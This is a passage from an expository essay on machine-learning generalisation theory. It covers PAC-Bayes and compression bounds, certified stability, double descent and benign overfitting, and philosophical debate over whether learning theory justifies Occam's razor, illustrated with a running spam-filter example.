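A *PAC-Bayes bound* does not need a codeword for each network, because it applies to a distribution over predictors. Before seeing the data, the company fixes a prior distribution P over networks, for example by letting every weight vary normally around its starting value. After training it chooses any distribution Q, such as the trained weights plus random noise, and draws a network from Q for each prediction. Let KL be the relative entropy between Q and P. With probability at least 1 − delta, every Q satisfies

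average R ≤ average R_emp + sqrt((KL + ln(2 sqrt(n)/delta)) / (2n)),

where the averages are over networks drawn from Q.

For a network fixed in advance, a refinement of Hoeffding's inequality shows that the mean of exp(2n × gap²) over training sets is at most 2 sqrt(n). This still holds when we average over P, because P does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − delta the average of exp(2n × gap²) over P is at most 2 sqrt(n)/delta on the company's own sample. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, used earlier for the mutual information bound, then shows that the average of 2n × gap² over any Q is at most KL + ln(2 sqrt(n)/delta). The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so 2n times the square of the average gap has the same limit, and the bound follows.

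If Q puts all its probability on a single predictor, the resulting bound is nearly the Occam bound. For the 50-bit spam rule, the margin is 0.046, compared with 0.043 from the Occam bound.

For networks, adding noise to the weights improves the bound. If P and Q both add normal noise of standard deviation s to each weight, KL is the squared distance that the weights moved in training, divided by 2s². If the weights moved a distance of 5 and s = 0.1, KL is 1,250 and the margin at n = 10,000 is 0.25, however many weights there are. With s = 0.01, the margin is 2.5. A network therefore gets a good bound only if its training error stays low when random noise is added to every weight. This condition is close to the sharpness measure that did well in the rankings.

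In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used gradient descent to search for a Q that minimised the bound. Their network had about 470,000 weights and sorted 55,000 MNIST digits into two groups. The bound on its error was 0.161, and its error on test digits was about 0.034. With random labels the bound was vacuous.

### Compressing the network

One can also shrink the network after training, by deleting some weights and rounding the others, and apply the Occam bound to the smaller network. Unlike sample compression, this method keeps no training examples. At 32 bits per weight, Inception takes 53 million bits, so its bound on CIFAR-10 is vacuous. If it could be compressed to 20,000 bits while still mislabelling only 5% of the training photographs, the bound on its test error would be 0.42.

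A bound based on description length can distinguish networks that fit true labels from those that fit random ones. Identifying one of the 10^50,000 ways to label the photographs takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that fits random labels almost never has a shorter description. The margin for a codeword of that length is 1.07, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. True labels follow patterns, so a network with a much shorter description may fit them.

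In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to bound the error of an ImageNet network at 96.5%, where guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues improved this to 93.5% in 2022 by letting the weights vary only within a small random subspace during training, which makes them easier to compress. Their bound for CIFAR-10 was 58%. Using part of the training data to choose the prior lowered the ImageNet bound to about 41%, but the remaining data then served much like a test set. Lotfi and colleagues later bounded the loss of a language model the size of GPT-2 at about 12 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 15.6 for guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens. All these bounds were far above the networks' error or loss on test data.

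### Certifying the stability of a training run

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, returned to stability and calculated it by computer for one algorithm and one training set. During ordinary training, their method also keeps an interval for each weight that is certain to contain the weight's value, whichever k training examples are replaced. Limiting the size of each example's gradient keeps the intervals from growing too fast. After training, the method passes an input through the network using the intervals. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The replacements can change the loss by at most the width of its final interval.

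This certificate covers training sets near the company's own, while the expected gap is an average over all training sets. To connect them, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker bound the stability of every training set that differs from the company's in at most k examples. They multiply the bound by exp(−k/sqrt(n)) and take the largest value over all k. The smallest value that valid bounds could give changes by a factor of at most exp(1/sqrt(n)) when one example changes, so they can apply McDiarmid's inequality to its logarithm. At delta = 0.05, the expected gap is at most 3.9 times the calculated value, for any n.

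The factor exp(−k/sqrt(n)) also lets the method avoid the random-label problem. With 500 examples and two classes, randomising the labels changes about 250 of them, which makes the factor about 0.00001. Instability on random labels therefore hardly affects the bound for true ones.

They tested the method on four tasks:

- separating two crescent-shaped clouds of artificial points
- telling odd MNIST digits from even ones
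- telling animals from vehicles and other objects in ten ImageNet classes
- recognising hate speech in tweets

For the photographs and the tweets, only a small classifier was trained, using features from an existing network. The tweets' features came from the language models Gemma 4 E2B, Qwen 3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the classifiers had one hidden layer of 16 units and were trained on 500 examples.

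The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier provable ones and about as tight as numerical estimates that carry no guarantee. One of those estimates consistently fell below the actual gap on the artificial points. But the intervals widen with every layer and training step, so the bounds are looser for deeper networks and longer training. The main theorem limits only the gap averaged over training sets, and the bound for the company's own sample is considerably looser.

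### Fitting noise and still predicting well

Suppose 10% of the labels in the company's mail are wrong at random. Then no filter can have a true risk below 0.1. A filter that fits every training email has zero training error, so its gap is at least 0.1 however many emails it is trained on. Statisticians traditionally expected such a filter to predict much worse than the best one, because it has memorised mistakes.

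Fitting mislabelled training data need not make a filter worse on new emails. A company could take a good 50-bit rule and add a list of the 1,000 mislabelled training emails as exceptions. The filter would then fit the training data perfectly but behave like the rule on new emails, with a true risk of 0.1. Peter Bartlett and colleagues called this *benign overfitting* in 2020. In their account, as Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, the learned function is the sum of a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the noise. Description length explains only the simple part. The bound is 0.143 for the rule alone but rises to 0.36 when the exceptions are added, even if we use sample compression to avoid writing out the emails.

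Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that neural networks, decision trees and ensembles exhibit a pattern called *double descent*. As the model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as classical theory suggests, and peaks where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly. Beyond that point the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

A calculation with newsletters shows the peak. Suppose open rates vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the company fits this variation with a weighted sum of features that do not help to predict it. Each feature is an independent normal random number with variance 1. The company minimises the squared training error and, if many weight lists fit exactly, chooses the one with the smallest norm. The table gives the expected losses for 10,000 newsletters.

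| Features | Training loss | Loss on new newsletters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 |
| 5,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |
| 9,900 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |
| 10,100 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.0111 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 0.0100 |

With about 10,000 features, there is little or no choice of weights, and fitting the noise requires very large ones. With ten million, each newsletter's features are almost unrelated to the others', so tiny weights can fit its noise without affecting predictions for other newsletters. Here the extra features carry no information, so the loss only returns to its starting level. Informative features could lower it further.

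If "simple" means having few parameters, this contradicts the idea that simple models generalise, since the model with ten million weights predicts about a hundred times better than the one with 9,900. The norm of the weights is a better guide to how well a model predicts. In this example the loss exceeds 0.01 by exactly the expected squared norm, which is about 1 near the peak and 0.00001 with ten million features. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that, for several of the methods Belkin's group tested, the second descent disappears if one counts the effective number of parameters, but they did not address deep networks.

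### A soft preference for simple solutions

Andrew Gordon Wilson's 2025 explanation does not limit the size of the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that, for Wilson, benign overfitting needs only a flexible class, a loss that requires a fit to the data, and a preference for the simpler of the predictors that fit. This *soft preference* makes complicated predictors less likely without excluding them.

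Suppose a company considers every rule it can write in its code and picks the shortest one that fits all 10,000 emails. If a 50-bit rule fits, the Occam bound is 0.0038. If the labels are coin tosses, the shortest rule that fits typically takes about 10,000 bits, and the bound is 0.69. The algorithm fits both data sets perfectly, as in the random-label experiment, but the bound is small only for the first.

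Networks can have such a preference before any training. Take as the prior P the distribution of networks with random weights, and let Q be P restricted to the networks that fit the training data. KL is then ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a network with random weights fits. For predictors without training errors, a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes bound is

average R ≤ 1 − exp(−(KL + ln(2 sqrt(n)/delta)) / n).

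If p is 2^−1,000 for 10,000 emails, this bound is 0.068. For coin-toss labels p is typically no more than about 2^−10,000, because the probabilities of all possible labellings add up to 1. The bound is then 0.50, which is the true risk.

Mingard and colleagues measured this preference in ten-layer networks that compute yes-or-no functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The number of functions with a description of K bits grows like 2^K, so a function picked uniformly at random is almost always complicated. When the networks' random weights had a small spread, the probability of each function fell roughly like 2^−K. This cancelled the growth in the number of functions, so every level of complexity was about equally likely. With a spread eight times as large, the preference was weaker. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average one, but there were so many complicated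 ones that the networks mostly produced those.

They then trained both kinds of network to zero error on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the true function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference made many more errors. When it was very complicated, both did badly. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* describes this as a general trade-off, in which a soft preference in an unlimited class avoids underfitting but guarantees a small gap only if the preference suits the problem.

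## Whether the bounds justify preferring simple hypotheses

Occam's razor recommends simple hypotheses in general, not only for problems that suit a simplicity preference. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of it. The first recommends simplicity for its own sake, because simple hypotheses are easier to use. The second is the claim that, of two hypotheses with the same training error, the simpler one probably has the lower true risk. Few people doubt that short rules are convenient, so the dispute is about whether simplicity also leads to lower risk.

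### An argument from the guarantees

Sterkenburg builds a justification on uniform convergence, which a class has if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Uniform convergence gives a company two guarantees. The training error is a reliable guide to true risk, and the filter with the lowest training error is nearly the best in its class. The argument has two premises:

- To have these guarantees, one must keep the hypothesis class simple, meaning that its VC dimension must be low.
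- One should aim to have these guarantees.

The conclusion is that one should keep the hypothesis class simple. Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends argument, a term from a branch of philosophy that studies which assumptions and methods a given kind of reliability requires.

The guarantees hold for every source of mail, so the argument does not assume that the best filter is simple. Suppose the best filter that weighs links against capital letters mislabels 40% of the training emails. The margin is 0.16, so unless the sample is one of the rare misleading ones, the filter's true risk is at least 0.24, and the company knows it needs other features. With a class of infinite VC dimension, it might have found a filter with no training errors, but it would have learned nothing about new mail.

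Sterkenburg identifies the weak point in the advice to aim for the guarantees. A company that cared only about these would shrink its class to a single filter, with a VC dimension of 0 and a margin of 0.012, and would have nothing to learn. How far it can reasonably shrink the class depends on what it knows about spam. Designers of neural networks usually know too little about their problem to specify a small class, so they choose large, general-purpose ones.

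### Trading fit for simplicity

In 2026 Sterkenburg extended the argument to classes of infinite VC dimension that can be divided into a sequence of simpler classes, such as the polynomials of all degrees. Structural risk minimisation gives guarantees for these classes, with an error margin that depends on which subclass the chosen hypothesis comes from. Sterkenburg argues that we should want such guarantees and that getting them requires trading fit for simplicity.

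Sterkenburg proves part of the claim that the trade is necessary by showing that, for any class of infinite VC dimension, minimising training error alone cannot give these guarantees. In the proof, a source draws emails uniformly from 2n emails that the class can label in every possible way, and each label is wrong with probability 1/3. Many training emails then appear only once, and the algorithm copies their labels, including the wrong ones. With probability above 1/45, the resulting filter's true risk exceeds the best filter's by at least 1/48. Such a source exists for every large n, so no sample size is enough for all sources.

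This proof rules out only one method. Cross-validation might give similar guarantees without an explicit penalty, and Sterkenburg concedes that no theorem excludes it.

Sterkenburg uses luckiness, an idea from work by Peter Grünwald and others on description length, to explain why someone should want guarantees that depend on where the chosen filter lies. Suppose the company has 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. It can minimise training error over the largest class or use structural risk minimisation with equal weights. The table gives the margins from the earlier formulas at n = 10,000.

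| VC dimension of the filter's class | Minimising training error | Structural risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.712 | 0.126 |
| 25 | 0.712 | 0.401 |
| 50 | 0.712 | 0.536 |
| 100 | 0.712 | 0.715 |

If a good filter lies in one of the small classes, the company gains a lot. If not, it loses 0.003.

That is little comfort to a company that already considers a margin of 0.712 useless. Sterkenburg replies that the company will also know which class its filter came from. In a small class, a low training error is good evidence that the filter works, and a high one is good evidence that it does not. If the filter comes from one of the largest classes, the margin is loose, but the data must have outweighed a large penalty for that class to be chosen, which suggests that the company ordered its classes badly. In each case the company knows whether to continue or start again. As Sterkenburg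 says, the step about the largest classes is informal, since it has no probability attached.

### Forster and Sober's argument from accuracy

Philosophers had already looked to statistics to justify preferring simple hypotheses. In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that simpler families of curves often predict better, and that a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike explains when. A family with more adjustable parameters can fit the training data more closely, but part of what it fits is noise. Akaike estimated how well the fitted curve will predict by taking its log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability it gives the training data) and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters.

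For squared loss and noise of known variance V, this amounts to adding 2kV/n to the training loss of a predictor with k parameters. In the earlier newsletter example, V = 0.01 and n = 10,000. With 100 useless features, the training loss is 0.0099, so the estimate is 0.0101, which matches the loss on new newsletters. With 5,000 features, the estimate is 0.015 and the loss on new newsletters is 0.020. With ten million features, the estimate is 20 and the loss is 0.010. Akaike's theorem assumes many more examples than parameters, so it does not cover the networks people now most want to explain.

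As in Sterkenburg's argument, we don't have to assume that the truth is simple. A parameter is worth adding if it improves the fit by more than its penalty. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of flexibility, since the sine rules have only one parameter and can fit any labels.

Sterkenburg reports a consensus among philosophers that such methods justify only a limited part of scientific practice. For example, Akaike's criterion does not explain why astronomers should prefer Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. Kelly objects more generally that Occam's razor should help people find the true theory, whereas learning theory is about passive prediction from a fixed source. People also act on their theories, which can change the source. In addition, the usual account of overfitting depends on noise. Sterkenburg accepts these points as limits on what learning theory covers. They are serious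 limits for justifying the razor in physics, but less serious for building a spam filter.

### Who decides what is simple

Forster and Sober themselves raised the subfamily problem. After seeing the data, a reasoner can invent a family whose only member is a wild curve through every point. This family has no adjustable parameters, so it receives no penalty. Structural risk minimisation seems to have the same loophole, because one can add a class containing only the wild curve. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantees cover only classes that the reasoner names before drawing the sample. This closes the loophole, but a company could still name a complicated filter in advance and give it a large weight.

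Several critics conclude that simplicity contributes nothing. Judea Pearl, who connected simplicity with credibility in 1978, added that its role was "only incidental to the analysis", because any equally small set of hypotheses would have given the same results. Sterkenburg recounts that in 2020 Daniel Herrmann made the same point against the 1987 theorem of Blumer and colleagues, by giving a parallel guarantee for an "Anti-Occam algorithm" that chooses from small classes of hypotheses with long descriptions.

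Sterkenburg agrees that the theory does not favour simple individual hypotheses, but argues that a class that can fit few patterns is simple in a reasonable sense. Unlike description length, VC dimension does not depend on the language used to write the hypotheses. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the electrical engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni prefer to call VC dimension an alternative to simplicity. The disagreement is mostly about the word "simplicity", but the choice of word matters if people take the result as support for short formulas or smooth curves.

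*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, by Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland, gives a short proof that a low VC dimension requires little of the individual filters. For any class and any fixed filter f, we can reverse each member's label on every email that f flags. Different labellings of a set of emails remain different after this change, so the new class shatters the same sets and has the same VC dimension. If f labels emails by coin toss, the class that weighs links against capital letters becomes a class of filters that are each wrong on about half of all mail, but its margin is still 0.16.

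The ordering of the classes is open to the same complaint. In 2022 Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco compared structural risk minimisation over a simple and a complex class with minimising training error over both classes combined. They calculated how many examples are enough to pick a predictor from the class that produced the data. The number was smaller for structural risk minimisation when that class was the simple one, and larger when it was the complex one. Sterkenburg points out that these numbers are upper bounds on the examples needed, so they do not prove that the penalty slows learning when the complex class produced the data. Still, the luckiness table shows the same pattern, though the loss there is much smaller than the gain.

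John Norton, a philosopher of science, draws the stronger conclusion that simplicity merely stands in for facts about the subject. On this view, starting with low-degree polynomials works only when the variables and the order in which families of curves are tried match the processes behind the data. If so, any justification of the razor is circular, because it assumes that the world is one where the razor works.

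Sterkenburg replies by citing Grünwald's remark that a learning method is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. In the earlier polynomial example, the bound was 0.228 for the filter of degree 2 and 0.320 for the filter of degree 10. With 10,000 emails, choosing degree 2 gives the better guarantee even if the true rule has degree 10.

This reply answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't explain which ordering to choose. Any 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 produce the same luckiness table, including classes made useless by a coin-tossing filter. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory cannot determine which ordering to use. So the argument supports ordering classes by flexibility in some way and penalising the more flexible ones, but familiar orderings, such as polynomial degree, need separate justification.

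### No free lunch

*No-free-lunch theorems* show that further work on VC dimension cannot supply that support. Suppose a rule assigns one of several values to each input, and we have seen its values at some of the inputs. Among all the rules that agree with those values, every possible value at an unseen input occurs equally often, so no algorithm's predictions of unseen values are better than chance on average over all rules. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states the version for classification. If there are two labels and every labelling of the inputs is equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on the inputs outside its training set.

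Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland give an example with 19 inputs, the numbers 0 to 18, and 19 possible outputs. All arithmetic wraps around at 19, so 20 becomes 1. In the data, the inputs 4, 8 and 11 have the outputs 4, 8 and 11 respectively. About 288 quintillion rules fit the data, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible output for the input 0.

Most people would guess the rule x, which gives 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the same three points and gives 9. Both guesses belong to classes of 361 rules. The first is one of the straight-line rules ax + b, and the second is one of the rules x³ − 4x² + ax + b. At n = 10,000 the margin is 0.021 for any class of 361 predictors, so it is the same for both classes. Learning theory seems to favour the first guess when the second is counted among all 130,321 cubic rules instead.

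The two classes suit different problems. Subtracting a member of one class from a member of the other gives a cubic, which is zero on at most three of the 19 inputs. If the true rule is x, every member of the cubic class is wrong on at least 16 inputs, and if the true rule is the cubic guess, every straight line is wrong on at least 16. The theory guarantees that the company will notice this failure, since the training error will be high, but the company cannot use the theory to predict which class will fail.

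The cubic class was tailored to the data, so its guarantee would be invalid for those three points. But someone could have chosen the same class before seeing the data, and the reason for thinking nobody would is the preference for simple hypotheses that needs justifying. Preferring low degree is not safe either. A function that outputs 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest is easy to describe, yet every straight line gets at least nine inputs wrong.

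Experience cannot provide the justification from scratch either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule, who survive a day only if their rule gives the right output for that day's input. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's rule fits the data. If the original population contained all rules in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will get the fourth day right. Learning from past problems which rules tend to be true is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies to it.

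Domingos used no-free-lunch theorems to argue that, for every domain in which simpler hypotheses are more accurate, there is another in which they are less accurate. Sterkenburg agrees that this rules out any absolute justification of Occam's razor, but argued in a 2021 paper with Grünwald that a relative one remains. To minimise training error, the user must first choose a hypothesis class. No-free-lunch theorems apply to the method with any particular class, while the guarantee compares the result with the best hypothesis in whichever class the user chose. Sterkenburg places this argument in the tradition of Charles Peirce, who held that inquiry always starts from existing beliefs and that the useful question is how to improve them. A relative justification doesn't help someone with no beliefs at all about spam, but such a person is hard to imagine.

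### Universal induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious answer in 1964. His *universal induction* mixes the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^−L, as in the Occam bound. Its performance measure is the *log loss*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred.

The mixture gives any sequence of data at least 2^−L times the probability that an L-bit program gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss is at most L bits more than the program's. If some 1,000-bit program predicts well, the mixture's average loss per outcome is at most 0.1 bits higher than that program's over 10,000 outcomes, and at most 0.001 bits higher over a million. The guarantee holds for every sequence, so it doesn't require independent draws.

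The weights again depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be larger than the data set. For data of any fixed length, one can get any prior by choosing a suitable universal language. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and give up on absolute simplicity. They measure a program's length on a computer that can look up everything the reasoner already has, such as stored files, libraries and other programming languages. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer connected to the internet can fetch it with a short command, so the text counts as simple relative to that computer.

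They prove that, up to a constant, a rival's log loss can be lower than that of this version of universal induction by at most the amount of information the rival's code contains about the data that the reasoner lacks. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information, even with random numbers. A rival that contains next year's sports results would have a lower log loss, but nobody can write one now. In the example with 19 inputs, a simple program can settle on the rule x after seeing one point, while identifying the cubic guess takes all three.

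This is a better answer to the no-free-lunch theorems than assuming that the world is simple. Ebtekar and colleagues claim that no method within the reasoner's reach will be much better than their predictor, not that their predictor will be accurate. But the argument now favours accessible hypotheses, which may not be simple. If the company has a twenty-test spam rule on file, a command that retrieves it may be shorter than a new rule with two tests.

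There are other limits:

- No computer can run universal induction, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce output. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it fails.
- The theorem covers only log loss. If the predictor must commit to 0 or 1 each time, an adversarial sequence can make it wrong every time, although one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time.
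- The fit to known data can still mislead. Lattimore and Hutter consider 16 inputs, each a string of four bits, with the first bit as the label. An algorithm that sees only the eight inputs starting with 0 will probably choose the rule "always 0", the simplest that fits, and get the other eight wrong. A random choice of training inputs would almost certainly avoid this.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved that, if Solomonoff's weights describe how likely each problem is, some algorithm does better than chance. They call this result "extremely weak", since it guarantees only that the error is below 1/2 for sufficiently large problems. The proof also assumes that structured problems are more likely, which a sceptic rejects.

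### Simplicity as a means to stability

Stability might justify preferring simple hypotheses while avoiding these disputes, because its definition does not mention simplicity, classes or languages. On this view, the preference helps because it stops the algorithm from depending too much on any one example. A penalty on the norm does this, and so does a penalty for moving away from prior shares.

The view has two advantages over the argument from VC dimension. It explains why a penalty can work when the class is too rich for uniform convergence, as with the infinite questionnaire. It also has a counterpart to the theorem Sterkenburg relies on, since every learnable problem has some stable rule that learns it. But other rules can learn the same problem without being stable, so a company that wants to learn need not use a stable method.

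Simplicity is also only loosely connected to stability. Any learning algorithm can be made stable by training it on a small random subset of the data, however complicated the resulting predictor is. But the lasso, which selects few features, is unstable when two features have the same values. An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly stable, so a stable algorithm also needs a low training error to predict well, as does one that uses a small hypothesis class.

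A deeper problem is that stability proofs rely on the same kind of choices as before. The squared-norm penalty pulls the weights towards zero, but the stability proof uses only the penalty's curvature, which would be the same if the penalty were lambda × ||w − c||² and pulled them towards any other fixed list of weights c. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about uniform convergence, where a standard bound depends on the radius of the set of allowed weights, not its distance from zero.

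The earlier support vector machine is an example. It weighed links and capital letters, and the weights (1, 2) labelled all the mail correctly. The table gives the results for lambda = 1 and three choices of c.

| Centre of the penalty | Training emails mislabelled | Training margin loss | Gap bound | Bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 20% | 0.728 | 0.037 | 0.765 |
| (1, 2) | 0% | 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
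| (−1, −2) | 100% | 1 | 0.037 | 1.037 |

All three machines are equally stable. With the centre at (−1, −2), the penalty keeps the weights within 0.5 of a filter that is wrong about everything, and the data cannot move them far enough away. Stochastic gradient descent leaves the choice of starting weights similarly open, because its stability bound depends on the step sizes and not on where the weights start. The company must also choose the units of its features, and the norm depends on that choice.

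There is still a reason to choose zero as the centre. If the company knows only that some good filter has a norm of at most B, zero has the smallest worst-case distance to that filter, because every other centre is farther than B from some filter that fits this description. This is a reason to prefer small weights without believing that the best weights are small, much like Sterkenburg's reason for structural risk minimisation, and it likewise depends on the chosen norm.

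A company that knows more about which filter works should centre the penalty somewhere other than zero. With a centre c, the penalty term in the earlier bound on average true risk becomes lambda × ||w* − c||², where w* is the good filter. For the filter (1, 2) and a centre at zero, the best lambda limited the average hinge loss on new mail to 0.063. If last year's filter is within 0.5 of the one the company needs, centring the penalty on last year's filter lowers the limit to 0.014, however large or complicated its weights were.
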